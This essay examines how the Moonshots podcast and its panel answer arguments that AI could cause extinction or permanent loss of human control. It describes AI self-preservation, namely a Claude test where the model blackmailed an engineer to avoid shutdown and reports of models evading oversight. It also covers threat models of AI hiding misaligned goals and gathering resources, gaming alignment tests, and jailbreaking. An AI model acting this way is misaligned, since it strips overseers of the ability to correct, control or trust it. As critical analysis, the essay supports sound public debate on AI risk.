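# How Moonshots with Peter Diamandis treats AI existential risk and safety arguments

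## What is Moonshots, and who speaks on it?

*Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* is a technology podcast that the American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has hosted since October 2022. Diamandis and a regular panel, who call themselves optimists, review news in artificial intelligence, robotics, energy, space and longevity. Some researchers argue that progress in AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, a possibility the field calls existential risk.

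The show airs that argument, and by late 2026 its host accepts much of it, but he mostly keeps his optimistic conclusion. The clearest evidence is *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026), a newsletter essay of 30 November. It asks the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to pace their progress deliberately and to put alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend, ahead of everything else. Diamandis reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) is unlikely to stay under the control of much less intelligent people, and he begins his reply with "Maybe." The warning has changed what he asks of the labs more than it has changed his hopes for technology. He still thinks it can bring what he calls abundance, meaning enough food, water,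 energy, health care and education for everyone.

### From interviews to a news panel

Diamandis trained as an engineer and a doctor and became known for running prize competitions. In 1994 he launched XPRIZE, a foundation that pays large sums to whoever first reaches a stated technical goal. A team won its first prize, $10 million for a private spaceflight, in 2004. He later co-founded Singularity University, which teaches executives about fast-moving technologies, and started Abundance360, a yearly summit for business leaders. The prize is a fair guide to his general approach to problems, which is to set a goal, put money behind it, and expect that someone will reach it.

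*Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, published by PHD Ventures, started as *Moonshots & Mindsets*. In a trailer dated 4 October 2022, Diamandis said he wanted to "convene problem solvers" (PHD Ventures episode list). For the first year or so he mostly interviewed one guest at a time, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (EP #7) or the NASA astrophysicist Amber Straughn (EP #26). In one of these interviews, in June 2023, he and Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google's research lab X, spent most of two hours discussing whether humanity needs saving from AI (EP #51).

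The news review developed alongside the interviews. Salim Ismail, an old colleague of Diamandis from Singularity University, appeared in November 2022 to talk about Twitter, the FTX crash and AI (EP #11), and by February 2024 the two were reviewing the latest AI news together (EP #87). The investor Dave Blundin had joined them by May 2025 for *The Trillion Dollar AI Reset* (2025), EP #170, part of a running segment titled "WTF is Happening in Tech This Week." By February 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross had joined as the fourth panelist. In *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), EP #230, Diamandis told listeners that this was the panel's second news recording that week because the news was "just incessant." Seven episodes came out between 2 and 17 September 2026, several of them over two hours long, and PHD Ventures listed 322 episodes in all by the time of EP #316 on 26 November.

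The show still runs long interviews, many of them from the Abundance360 stage, but the panel now sets the tone, and its format means the audience usually hears a safety argument as one news item among several. In Moonshots' *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026), EP #291, the panel discussed the push to slow the AI race, OpenAI's delayed share listing and five potential bioweapon cases that Anthropic had flagged. EP #286 covered both the debate over banning superintelligence and Tesla's $30,000 robotaxi. An argument with several steps is hard to make well in this format. The most obvious exception is EP #288 of 11 September 2026, "Should we slow down AI progress?", which runs for two hours and 44 minutes.

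It is hard to say how many people listen to Moonshots. Diamandis introduces the show as "the number one podcast in AI and exponential tech" without naming a ranking. Link Ventures, Blundin's investment firm, advertises "10M+ views" for it but gives no period. Both claims are promotional, and neither shows how many people hear a given episode.

### The panel

Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, a page promoting the show's September 2026 live event, names Ismail, Blundin and Wissner-Gross as the "Moonshots Mates" who join Diamandis every week.

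Ismail was the founding executive director of Singularity University and sold a company to Google. He is the lead author of *Exponential Organizations*, a management book about companies that grow unusually fast, and he wrote its second edition with Diamandis. He runs OpenExO, which grew out of the book's ideas, and is a partner in a venture fund.

Blundin is a venture capitalist with a long technical background. According to his Link Ventures biography, he has co-founded 24 companies and was working on quantization as early as 1990. Quantization, now routine, means storing a neural network's numbers with less precision so that the network takes less computing power to run.

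Wissner-Gross founded the company Reified and is the first author of *Solve Everything*, a nine-chapter paper written with Diamandis. The two presented it on EP #230 as a route to abundance by 2035, and Diamandis compared it to *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read forecasts of very fast AI progress. The comparison is a little odd because AI wipes out humanity in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

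Emad Mostaque, founder of the AI company Intelligent Internet, is often the fifth member. He joined the other four for the Abundance Summit's *Moonshots Podcast Live Episode* (2026) and appeared on at least five episodes in August and September 2026, including EP #288. He has also publicly stated his P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.

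All five men start, run or finance technology companies, and none of them works on AI safety for a living. Listeners therefore hear the case for existential risk either second-hand from a panellist or from a guest.

### The abundance thesis

Diamandis has argued for more than a decade, in books written mostly with the journalist Steven Kotler, that technology makes scarce things cheap and plentiful. Their latest, *We Are as Gods*, came out in April 2026, and Kirkus Reviews calls it a "self-help manifesto for an AI-shaped future." They usually cite long-term trends as evidence. In *Technology Solved Scarcity*, a summary of the book, they say that over the past twenty years more than 200 million people have escaped extreme poverty, more than a billion have gained electricity and more than two billion have gained safe drinking water. Independent data back them up on falling child mortality.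 Our World in Data reports that the rate in the less developed and least developed countries halved in twenty years, and that most people do not know it.

Kotler and Diamandis base the thesis on the way improvements lead to further improvements. Clean water reduces disease, so more children survive, and women who no longer spend their days carrying water can start businesses. They see AI as the largest step so far. Expertise used to take decades to acquire, which limited what people could do about every other problem. They argue that once AI makes reasoning, design and research available on demand, that limit will disappear and small groups will be able to take on problems that only governments could handle before.

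Some of the supporting numbers are weaker than the trends. Kotler and Diamandis value a current smartphone at roughly $7.1 million in 1980s technology and conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires. The $7.1 million is an estimate of what the phone's functions would once have cost, not of what its owner can spend on rent or medicine.

The poverty and mortality figures are much more reliable, but they support only the claim that past technologies, under human control, made most lives better. They provide almost no evidence about whether an AI that could outthink its makers would stay under human control. Child mortality could keep falling for years while a lab built something it could not control. Kotler and Diamandis list polarized populations, carbon emissions and unemployment from automation as costs, but not loss of control over AI. They warn that without far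 better cooperation abundance "will collapse under its own weight." They also attribute much of the public's gloom to a brain that overweights threats, an idea that Diamandis later extends into a case against fear itself.

### The argument for existential risk

The argument, roughly, starts by supposing that the labs succeed in building systems that are better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and research. People have kept control of their tools so far because the tools could not outthink them, and they would lose that advantage. Such a system's actions would depend on its goals. Developers shape a modern model's goals only indirectly, by rewarding the outputs they like and adjusting the network until it produces more of them. This training shapes behaviour in the situations the developers thought to include, but different goals can produce the same good behaviour there and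 different behaviour elsewhere. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to hide it, gather resources and avoid shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way. More caution would help, but each lab expects its rivals to keep going, so it has a reason to test less and release sooner. The argument does not require a malicious machine, and it does not show that disaster is certain. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, whether safe superintelligence is possible, Aguirre answered, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not."

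A critic can dispute any step of the argument. Training might instil goals more reliably than the argument assumes, or the labs might agree on limits. But a critic cannot dismiss the argument as plain hostility to technology. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) starts from a premise that Diamandis could share, that deeper understanding of the world brings more power to improve it, and adds that it also brings more power to damage it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a later talk on superintelligence, recalls the American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo of 1954. The bomb's designers were experts who wanted the test to go well, but the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 6 they expected, and the fallout killed people.

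### Who has money in it

The people on the show have a financial stake in the industry they discuss. Diamandis and Blundin invest together through their Link-XPV fund, which targets AI start-ups at the seed and incubation stages, according to KKCG, an investment group that put money into it. Diamandis invited listeners to "Apply to Dave's and my new fund" in the episode notes of August and early September 2026, and Link Ventures uses the podcast's view count to promote itself to founders.

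Blitzy, which makes AI software that writes code for large companies, sponsors the podcast. When it announced a $200 million funding round at a $1.4 billion valuation in May 2026, Blitzy named Blundin's firm, Link Ventures, among its existing investors. PHD Ventures lists Blitzy's chief executive, Brian Elliott, as a panelist that month on EP #254, where the topics included the White House's vetting of AI models.

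Google may matter even more because it is an advertiser that owns a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, and the panel discusses whether such labs should slow down. Google advertises its start-up programme on the show and is a partner in the live event, where a $2 million prize went to businesses built with its Gemini models.

The other panellists have ventures of their own. Ismail invests, and Mostaque runs an AI company. The summary of EP #230 lists Physical Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to use AI to solve physics, as part of Wissner-Gross's portfolio. The start-up's chief executive, Matt Pines, was a guest on EP #285. Moonshots did not mention the connection in its published notes for that episode, though the speakers may have done so on air. Abundance360 supplies the show with guests and gets publicity in return.

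Most of these people would lose money if AI development halted for long. That gives them a reason, perhaps one they don't notice, to find arguments against a halt convincing and to go easy on guests from companies they partly own. They could still be right, since whether a pause would reduce the danger depends on how labs and governments would behave. Their beliefs may also have come before their investments, as Diamandis was writing about abundance long before this fund existed, and an investor would gain nothing from a catastrophe. Knowing their interests helps a listener judge what they say. When someone who makes money from fast AI progress says it should slow down, as Diamandis did in November 2026, that deserves more weight than the same person's reassurance.

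### Dismissed, acknowledged or absorbed

We can judge how the panel treats an argument better by how it affects the speaker's conclusion than by the speaker's tone. A speaker can joke about doomers, an often dismissive label for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and still answer them properly, or sound grave without changing their own conclusion.

A speaker *dismisses* an argument when they set it aside without answering it. They *acknowledge* it when they grant its force and change their conclusion as a result, for instance by supporting a delay or raising their estimate of the risk. They *absorb* it when they grant its force but keep their optimistic conclusion.

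When a guest says that nobody can yet check what a superintelligence really wants, a host can dismiss, acknowledge or absorb the point. A host who dismisses it might reply that people also panicked about electricity, then move to the next story. A host who acknowledges it might say that labs should therefore not build a superintelligence until somebody can check. Absorbing the point is the hardest response to spot because it sounds like agreement. The host would say that alignment is the most important problem of our time, that the best minds are on it, and that abundance arrives by 2035.

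A panellist who explains why a step in the argument fails has engaged with it, so a reasoned rebuttal is none of the three and should be judged on its merits. One speaker can also respond differently to different parts of the case, for example by accepting that competition makes labs careless but dismissing the worry about goals. Two panellists in the same episode can disagree on both points.

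## How do the hosts answer the argument that AI could end humanity?

Diamandis's oldest answer is that technology has made life longer and richer for two centuries, so AI should too. He and his co-hosts have since added that people can raise an AI to be good and that the odds favour abundance. Most recently, he has argued that fear is itself a danger. Each answer has some merit, but none shows that people could control a system far more capable than they are.

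### The record of progress

In September 2023 Diamandis staged a debate with "Nigel", a chatbot with a synthetic voice. His chief AI officer, Steve Brown, had built it from pessimistic news sources. Ray Data Co's summary numbers the episode, *1 on 1 With a Doomsday AI*, as EP 62, but PHD Ventures lists it as EP #63 and gives #62 to a conversation with an AI clone of Diamandis, released the same day.

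Nigel complained mostly about money and power, saying that AI would take people's jobs, that elites would keep the gains, and that the whole thing was "another way for the powerful to control and manipulate us." When the conversation reached superintelligence, about nine minutes in, Nigel called it "a recipe for disaster." Diamandis asked what policies Nigel would adopt. Nigel suggested regulation, transparency, ethical guidelines and spending on education, but doubted that any of it would work. After they discussed whether developers should put pro-human values into the training data, Diamandis turned to his long-run figures. He said that half of all children died before age five a century ago, that fewer than 5% do now, and that extreme poverty has also fallen.

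Extinction came up, but these figures do not refute the argument that AI could cause it. They do count against some of what Nigel said about inequality, because a collapse in child deaths is hard to reconcile with the claim that new technology serves only the powerful. They are weaker evidence about extinction because people can only draw up such charts if the catastrophe has not happened. If every decade carried a 5% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of getting through ten decades would still be about 60% (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and the survivors would have the same graphs. A century of progress is good evidence against a very high risk but much weaker evidence against a risk of a few per cent per decade, and superintelligence did not exist in any past decade.

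The set-up was another weakness, because Diamandis's team had built his opponent and no safety researcher took part. In the debrief, he said the turning point came when he agreed with Nigel and then redirected the conversation. That is a way to change someone's mood, and it would work just as well if the person's worry were correct.

Diamandis's clone, "PeterBot", gave the more careful answer. Moonshots (2023) introduced it as a model of his optimistic thinking and spent most of its 26 minutes on jobs and deepfakes, with about five on superintelligence. Diamandis asked whether a more intelligent system is also more "freedom loving" and "lifeloving", an idea close to the one Mo Gawdat brings to the show. PeterBot replied that the outcome "depends on how we design and guide its growth." Diamandis also conceded that, although he believed people could solve any problem, he worried about the time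 frame, because democracies take months or years to react and "we may not have months or years." He ended by saying that he agreed with much of what he had heard but wanted to dig deeper.

Diamandis was still relying on the historical record in 2026. In *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*, an episode of another podcast, Into the Impossible, Keating asked him about the physicist and journalist Adam Becker, who argues that the technology industry's utopia will end in dystopia. "Oh my God, what a loser," Diamandis replied. He then listed child mortality, life expectancy and literacy, and asked where Becker thought the gains had come from. The insult simply dismisses Becker. The data are a real reply to someone who denies that technology has helped people, but Becker's claim, as Keating put it, was about where the industry is now heading.

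### Raising a good AI

A more direct answer is that people will shape an AI's goals. Diamandis and Ismail discussed a version of this answer in EP 94, a recap of the 2024 Abundance360 summit. According to Ray Data Co's summary of that episode, *Leading Experts Predictions on the Future of AI & AGI*, Elon Musk's advice was to "raise it like a kid" and make AI as truthful as possible. He drew the lesson that nobody should force an AI to lie from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer ordered to hide the mission's purpose kills most of the crew.

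An AI that reliably told the truth about its aims would help a great deal, because people could ask about them and stop if they disliked the answer. But honesty would only help people discover a bad goal, and they would still need a way to give the AI a good one. Honesty is also hard to train. Developers can reward answers that human graders believe, which works much like rewarding true answers until the system learns to fool the graders. The comparison with a child also overlooks that children evolved to want affection and approval, whereas a neural network has to learn any human values from training. It is reasonable to hope that a network will learn good values from human writing, which contains a lot about how to behave well, but that writing also contains a lot about how to behave badly.

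In Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*, Diamandis argues that AI systems learn how to act from dystopian science fiction. He cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers traced this behaviour to the training data. Diamandis responded with the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction that future models can learn from.

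This is the hosts' most concrete reply because they name a cause and propose a remedy, but it covers only one cause. According to the argument for existential risk, an AI would resist shutdown to protect almost any goal, whatever it had read, so better stories would do little to prevent that.

Diamandis also expects intelligence to bring wisdom, which he defined as choosing well among possibilities. He told Keating that a superintelligence will simulate "a hundred billion different scenarios" and report which has the best outcome. Such a system would predict outcomes very well, but which outcome counts as "best" depends on what the system values, and more simulations would not settle that.

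EP 94 has an even more hopeful version, though the summary does not attribute it to either host. In this version, an AI a billion times smarter than people would treat them as people treat pets, helping them to thrive, and would have no reason to take their resources because the universe has plenty. The comparison overstates how well humans treat animals. They breed pets to suit themselves and treat most other useful animals far worse. More importantly, pets don't decide their own future. If existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, then a world where humans are well-kept pets would be an existential catastrophe. The argument about resources also fails, because an AI with the wrong goal could have all the materials it needed and still treat people as a problem, since they could switch it off or build a rival.

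The recap also included the claim that containment is already impossible. On this account, people had once proposed two absolute barriers, keeping AI off the internet and not letting it write its own code, but developers broke both almost at once, leaving only guidance. That is a large concession to make in passing. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the extinction argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. If it is right about goals, someone who has given up on containment has nothing to fall back on, so they need a strong reason to think it is wrong, and Musk's advice on child-rearing is not strong enough.

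### Musk's 10 to 20%

At the summit, Musk also estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes a global disaster. EP 94 contrasted this with an 80 to 90% chance of abundance.

Musk's disaster need not mean extinction, but if it did, his upper figure of 20% would imply 1.6 billion expected deaths among 8 billion people, and his lower figure of 10% would imply 800 million. Expected deaths are an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. At the upper figure, there is an 80% chance that nobody dies and a 20% chance that everybody does. The phrase "an 80% chance of abundance" describes the same odds but makes them sound like a good bet.

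The recap was also too favorable in counting the entire 80 to 90% chance of avoiding disaster as abundance. That range includes outcomes in which AI disappoints, or in which a few owners get rich while most people lose their work. Nigel's complaints about jobs and elites could come true even if the disaster never happens.

An optimist could fairly reply that abundance saves lives too, so the calculation should include those lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. But each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk by one point. The risk estimate is one man's guess, and the arithmetic doesn't make it more reliable, but anyone who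 accepts it should be very interested in what would lower the risk. In its summary, Ray Data Co criticises the recap for presenting its speakers' claims without challenge.

### Fear as the danger

By 2026 the panel had reason to worry about public fear of AI. Moonshots (2026) opened EP 248, in April, with the news that a 20-year-old had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the episode, the suspect was on a Discord server linked to Pause AI, a campaign to halt AI development. The opening also described social unrest arising from fear and a shortage of jobs, and reported that only 23% of the public felt optimistic about AI.

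In his newsletter *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, which gives his own views and not his co-hosts', Diamandis argues that fear of AI can itself lead to bad outcomes. He says the brain is biased toward threats, and that people pay ten times more attention to bad news than to good. Fear releases norepinephrine and cortisol. Citing the Yale neuroscientist Amy Arnsten, he says these chemicals take the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and complex problems, "offline" and strengthen more primitive responses. He argues that frightened people therefore think in minutes when they need to think in decades. He also compares civilisations to motorcyclists, who steer toward whatever they stare at, a mistake they call target fixation. He thinks people who stare only at dystopias will steer toward them.

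Both points are about how people respond to danger, not how large the danger is. A frightened person may reason badly about a real threat. The stress effect also seems to describe someone who has just been attacked better than a researcher who spends a year on a risk assessment. And looking at the gap beside the tree to avoid target fixation is good advice only because there is a real obstacle, which the rider has already seen.

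It is doubtful that societies move toward the futures they focus on. Scientists warned in the 1970s and 1980s that common industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments faced that danger and agreed to phase the chemicals out. Alarm has also led to destructive panic, and Diamandis could cite the attack on Altman's house as an example. The outcome may depend on whether the warning gives people something useful to do.

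He seems to half agree. The essay has an alarming subtitle, "The 18 Months That Decide the Century", and he complains that chief executives raise the alarm without explaining what they are doing about it. On a generous reading, he wants people to move quickly from fear to action, and he follows the argument with a list of steps for the labs. Someone could hold that view and still think the risk is very high. But listeners who have spent years hearing that pessimism is a quirk of the brain could easily take "fear is harmful" to mean "there is little to fear".

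### Three replies to Harari

The essay responds to *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation in The Humanist Review between Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Diamandis thinks three of Harari's ideas feed the fear.

Diamandis quotes Harari, who describes the labs' bet as "we will create gods and they will be our slaves" and says that real gods would not remain slaves. Diamandis calls this a false dichotomy. He argues that a superintelligence could have its own interests and still support human flourishing, much as a mother is far more capable than her infant and wants only the best for it. He takes the analogy from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

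This is logically valid, because if a benevolent god is possible, then god and slave are not the only options. But the analogy describes an aligned system without explaining how anyone would build one. Evolution shaped a mother's attachment over millions of years, because mothers who cared for their infants left more descendants. The infant had no part in designing it. Hinton himself has not taken much comfort from the analogy. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that "I actually think the risk is more than 50%."

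Diamandis is also inconsistent about who the parent is. A few lines after comparing AI to a mother and humans to her infant, he writes that "we are raising a new form of intelligence". Here the AI is the child, as it was for Musk. The two comparisons are compatible only if they describe different stages, with people raising the AI while they are stronger and the AI later becoming the mother and people the infant. If people raised it badly, they would find out when the roles reversed, too late to correct it.

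Harari's second idea is that abundance will come either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis answers that an AI wanting more computing power and energy "has every reason to help us build" fusion plants, solar power in space and asteroid mines, and that the same advances would make food, water and health care cheaper for everyone. Such an AI would plausibly want fusion, but it would want to build it with people and share the output only if it needed them or cared about them. At first it might well need them, since people run the factories and the grid. Robots could end that dependence, after which the AI would cooperate and share only if it cared about people.

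Diamandis appears to see this, because he goes on to say that the real point is "authorship": humanity must write the objective functions, the quantities that AI systems try to maximise. Developers can specify what they reward in training, but the finished system may not pursue the same thing. As the objective, he proposes abundance for everyone on Earth, so that they can enjoy life and pursue a purpose. This aim is humane, but it does not include a say in how the world is run, so people could have much of what it promises and still live like the pets of a kind owner.

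Diamandis concedes the most in his third reply, where he answers "Maybe" to Harari's doubts about long-run control. He adds that the goal is alignment, "measured and maximized ahead of everything else," and was never control alone. This goes much further than anything he told Nigel, and it accepts a central part of the case for existential risk. It also makes safety depend entirely on alignment if people lose control. Alignment would have to be right by then and stay right afterwards, since nobody could repair it. Yet Diamandis says in the same essay that no agreed, independent benchmark for alignment exists, so he wants the labs to maximise something that, by his own account, they cannot yet properly measure.

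### Where the co-hosts stand

Ismail argued in EP 94 that more conscious beings do less harm, so the way to make AI safe is to make it as conscious as possible, as fast as possible. Humanity is the obvious counterexample, since it has done more damage to other species than any less conscious animal has. He might reply that the gentlest people are the most aware, but that uses "conscious" to mean something like "morally thoughtful", which makes the theory circular. There is also no accepted test for machine consciousness, so a lab could not tell whether it was succeeding.

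In 2024 Ismail concluded from his theory that AI development should speed up, whereas Diamandis in 2026 wants it paced while researchers work on alignment. If Ismail is wrong about the link between consciousness and kindness, his plan would produce a powerful system with experiences and interests of its own, which people would find harder to justify switching off. He may have changed his mind since 2024.

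Diamandis said in 2023 that Mostaque, like Gawdat, considers the content an AI learns from the most critical part of training a future superintelligence. This is close to Diamandis's own view of Hollywood, and both views are limited because training data is only one of the things that shape an AI's goals.

Wissner-Gross's best-documented belief is about AI's capabilities. Diamandis quoted him to Keating as saying "Math is cooked", meaning that large language models will solve mathematics. As Diamandis described it, their paper *Solve Everything* proposes building benchmarks, measuring progress against them and iterating quickly, until physics, chemistry and biology are solved too. Diamandis expected this within five years, but admitted that this was partly a matter of belief. Wissner-Gross's call for an alignment benchmark applies the same method to safety. The method suits mathematics because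 a computer can check a proof, but an alignment test can only check behaviour, and a system that had learned to recognise the test could pass it whatever its goals. If Wissner-Gross is right about how fast capabilities will grow, there is also less time to find a better method.

Blundin's position on alignment is harder to determine, as are the co-hosts' views on AI personhood, the idea that an AI system could have legal standing or rights, because transcripts of the panel's news episodes often run the speakers together without naming them. In the opening of EP 248, for example, one panellist says that 99% of people are "underreacting and unaware", which could express either worry or excitement about AI. A panellist, possibly the same one, also tells people who dislike AI, "If you don't want to use it, fine. Let other people use it". That is a fair answer to someone who objects to chatbots,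 but it doesn't answer the extinction argument, because people who never used AI would die with everyone else.

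## What happens when a guest brings the warning?

Guests have warned Moonshots listeners about AI since 2023, but mostly about what people would do with it. When speakers discussed AI escaping control by itself, they tended to move on within a question or two, usually to jobs or the abundance they expected. Emad Mostaque, a regular guest who puts the odds of doom at 50%, explained his fears at length on other podcasts.

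### Gawdat's dangerous interval

Shortly before EP 51, in June 2023, Mo Gawdat texted Diamandis that "we're seriously running out of time." According to Ray Data Co's summary of Moonshots' *AI Expert's Urgent Wake-Up Call*, Gawdat based his warning on four "inevitables" from his book *Scary Smart*: AI is happening, it will surpass human intelligence, bad things will happen, and eventually a utopia will emerge.

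He expected harm to come mainly from people. In his account, AI starts as a useful tool, less capable than its users. Greedy or frightened people then control very powerful AI for a time, before it becomes a superintelligence that is probably benevolent. He expected the middle period's effects on jobs, truth, democracy and the concentration of power to appear within two or three years. He called existential risk real but said nobody could yet know its probability. Moonshots gave about an hour of the recording to a chapter titled "The AI Debate: Real Danger?", where the danger discussed came mostly from people.

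Gawdat had two reasons to expect a kind superintelligence, and they don't fit together well. One was that AI learns its values from human behaviour, as a child learns from its parents. He compared it to the infant Superman, who could have become a villain in a different family. The other was that more intelligent life forms have more respect for other life. If that were true, human behaviour would hardly affect whether a superintelligence was kind.

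The standard objection to the second reason is that capability and goals can vary independently, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, which does not determine what those goals are. For example, a chemist who can design an antidote knows most of what a poisoner needs to know. The thesis does not imply that a superintelligence will be hostile, only that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, so somebody still has to give it good goals and check that it has adopted them.

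Ray Data Co records no such objection from Diamandis and suggests that his optimism may have softened his questions. His clone, PeterBot, came closer to raising it three months later, when it told him that the outcome would depend on how people designed the system. Gawdat returned in February 2025, this time with Salim Ismail on the panel. In *AGI Is Here You Just Don't Realize It Yet* (Diamandis, 2025), Gawdat again predicted a dystopia followed by a utopia, which Ray Data Co judged "relatively unchallenged." Ismail disagreed mostly about timing. He expected AI to take ten years to transform ordinary life, citing self-driving cars, which worked long before most people could ride in one.

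By then, Gawdat had the acronym FACE RIPS for his list of near-term harms, which covers finance, autonomous weapons, cybersecurity, employment, regulation, information, privacy and social cohesion, but not loss of control.

### Kotler and the "code god"

In June 2025, Gawdat appeared on EP 177 with Steven Kotler, Diamandis's co-author (Moonshots, 2025). Diamandis asked whether more intelligence brings more benevolence, and Gawdat tried to show from physics that it does. He said that the universe drifts towards disorder, that intelligence imposes order on it, and that greater intelligence does this with less waste, as when people replace fossil fuels with solar power. Because war is extremely wasteful, he argued, an AI commander told to kill a million people would find the order stupid and settle the matter with the other side's AI.

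This argument is about means: a more efficient system wastes less in reaching its goal, whatever the goal is, and an efficient army still wins by killing people. Gawdat seemed to accept this about five minutes later, when he called intelligence "a force with no polarity" that could serve good or kill everyone. He then put his hope in wisdom, which he said people generally apply to good. Nobody asked how a developer would make sure a system was wise as well as intelligent. Diamandis then asked whether humanity can survive *without* a superintelligence.

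Kotler had opened the episode by calling AI "massively overhyped." He said his human editor could not get past the second sentence of text he had polished with AI, and that people had made similar promises about the metaverse. He also noticed that everyone he saw on stage talking about AI was making a living from it. Much of the rest of the episode was about work, purpose and human cooperation. Based on the transcript's timestamps, roughly 15 of the episode's nearly 90 minutes deal with whether an AI would turn on people or escape their control, and much of that time is spent on reassurance.

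Some of Gawdat's reassurance was odd. He thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, because a system that could easily do so would find people too irrelevant to bother with. He then said AI was more likely to kill people without noticing them, as a walker steps on an anthill. This is a well-known extinction scenario, but the conversation moved on to *Star Trek* and how cavemen lived.

Gawdat's gravest forecast was a "drastic event" within two or three years that would hit the economy, frighten everyone or kill several million people. The episode then cut to Diamandis advertising a skin-care product. When it resumed, Diamandis asked whether a superintelligence would be a benevolent god or a Terminator, and answered that he did not see such systems as Skynet, the fictional network that attacks humanity. He thought Hollywood had invented the idea of an AI that wants our energy, which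 he considered plentiful. He was looking forward to breakthroughs in physics, chemistry and biology over the following year or two.

Gawdat also said that an AI might turn on people if they became "really annoying," for example by treating it as the enemy after mass job losses. He added that even if all of humanity decided to address the existential risk, "we don't know how." He concluded that people might as well focus on near-term harms.

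That conclusion does not follow, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and Gawdat was certain that one was coming, research on control is urgent. His answer makes sense only if superintelligence will turn out well anyway, the claim he could not support. Diamandis's next question was how to prepare children, society and leaders for the next few years.

He returned to the subject later in the hour, when he complained that AI had no off switch and asked what "safety valves" existed, since he could see no action from political leaders. Kotler asked the other two whether they would move to a planet where AI developed at a tenth of the speed. Gawdat said he would go back to 2016 that very day. Diamandis said that today's AI was nearly all upside but that he was "so concerned" about the next two to five years. Then somebody called the slower planet a fantasy, and the exchange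 ended with a joke about space hotels.

At the end, Diamandis said his greatest near-term fear was malevolent people using AI, and he looked forward to a "benevolent super intelligence stabilizing the world." Gawdat expected an AI to take charge and stop the killing in 12 to 15 years. In February he had said the dystopia would last only five to seven years. Kotler replied that wanting to "invent a code god to save you from yourselves" was maybe the craziest thing he had heard since a young AI executive told a room to trust him.

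Kotler objected to relying on a machine to do what people should do for themselves. That is not quite the orthogonality thesis, but it challenged the weakest part of Gawdat's argument. If misuse is the danger and superintelligence is the solution, every warning about misuse becomes a reason to reach superintelligence sooner. Gawdat plainly did not want a race, but people who do want one can use his argument as an excuse unless somebody can show that the superintelligence will be friendly.

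### Mostaque's coin toss

Mostaque does not assume a friendly rescuer. In the spring of 2026, Liron Shapira asked him for his P(Doom) in the Doom Debates podcast episode *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, then spent much of an hour and three-quarters on the reasons for it.

In Mostaque's main scenario, developers build a capable AI for some ordinary purpose and it acquires a drive to persist. It spreads and concludes that the only way to prevent a rival AI is to get rid of the humans who could build one. He also has a version he says people find easier to picture: "a billion robots and a bad firmware upgrade."

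One of Mostaque's reasons is that developers school their models but don't give them the moral upbringing children get at home. He argues that models absorb every kind of human character, and that further training teaches them to behave in public while the other characters remain underneath. His evidence is jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get round a model's restrictions. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator breaks new models within hours, and Mostaque said he might lower his estimate if a model withstood Pliny's attacks. A jailbreak needs a human attacker, so it is more direct evidence about misuse than about a model pursuing its own ends, but it does suggest that training often hides unwanted behaviour without removing it.

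He also pointed to the labs' own safety reports, where he sees more evasion and more attempts at self-preservation as the models improve. He thinks danger no longer requires a giant data centre. A Qwen model from Alibaba, small enough to share easily, had already reached the level of the previous summer's best systems. If he is right, the number of people who could cause a catastrophe will grow quickly.

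Mostaque is "a bit terrified" by the idea of a truth-maximising AI, because it might experiment on people at mass scale and would have a logical reason never to let anyone turn it off. His example illustrates a point that nobody had put to Gawdat. People would be in the system's way no matter how intelligent it was, even if it were perfectly devoted to a goal that sounds noble. The example also counts against Musk's advice at the 2024 summit to make AI as truthful as possible, at least if an AI took that advice literally.

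Mostaque's 50% figure is less solid than his reasons. He told Shapira that he sees two outcomes, doom or utopia, with little in between, but two outcomes need not be equally likely. On Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, he called the figure "a coin toss" and said there was no real way to quantify such things. The figure is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

Mostaque's own plan, which is also his company's business, is to give every citizen an open-source AI and every government an AI policy adviser. He is building the adviser with a Saudi foundation and Diamandis. Shapira also asked how far the plan would reduce the risk if everybody supported it, and Mostaque said he found it hard to see his estimate falling below 30 or 40%. When Shapira suggested that the new network could go rogue as well, Mostaque agreed. He thought a treaty to pause AI would be valuable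 but "probably too late."

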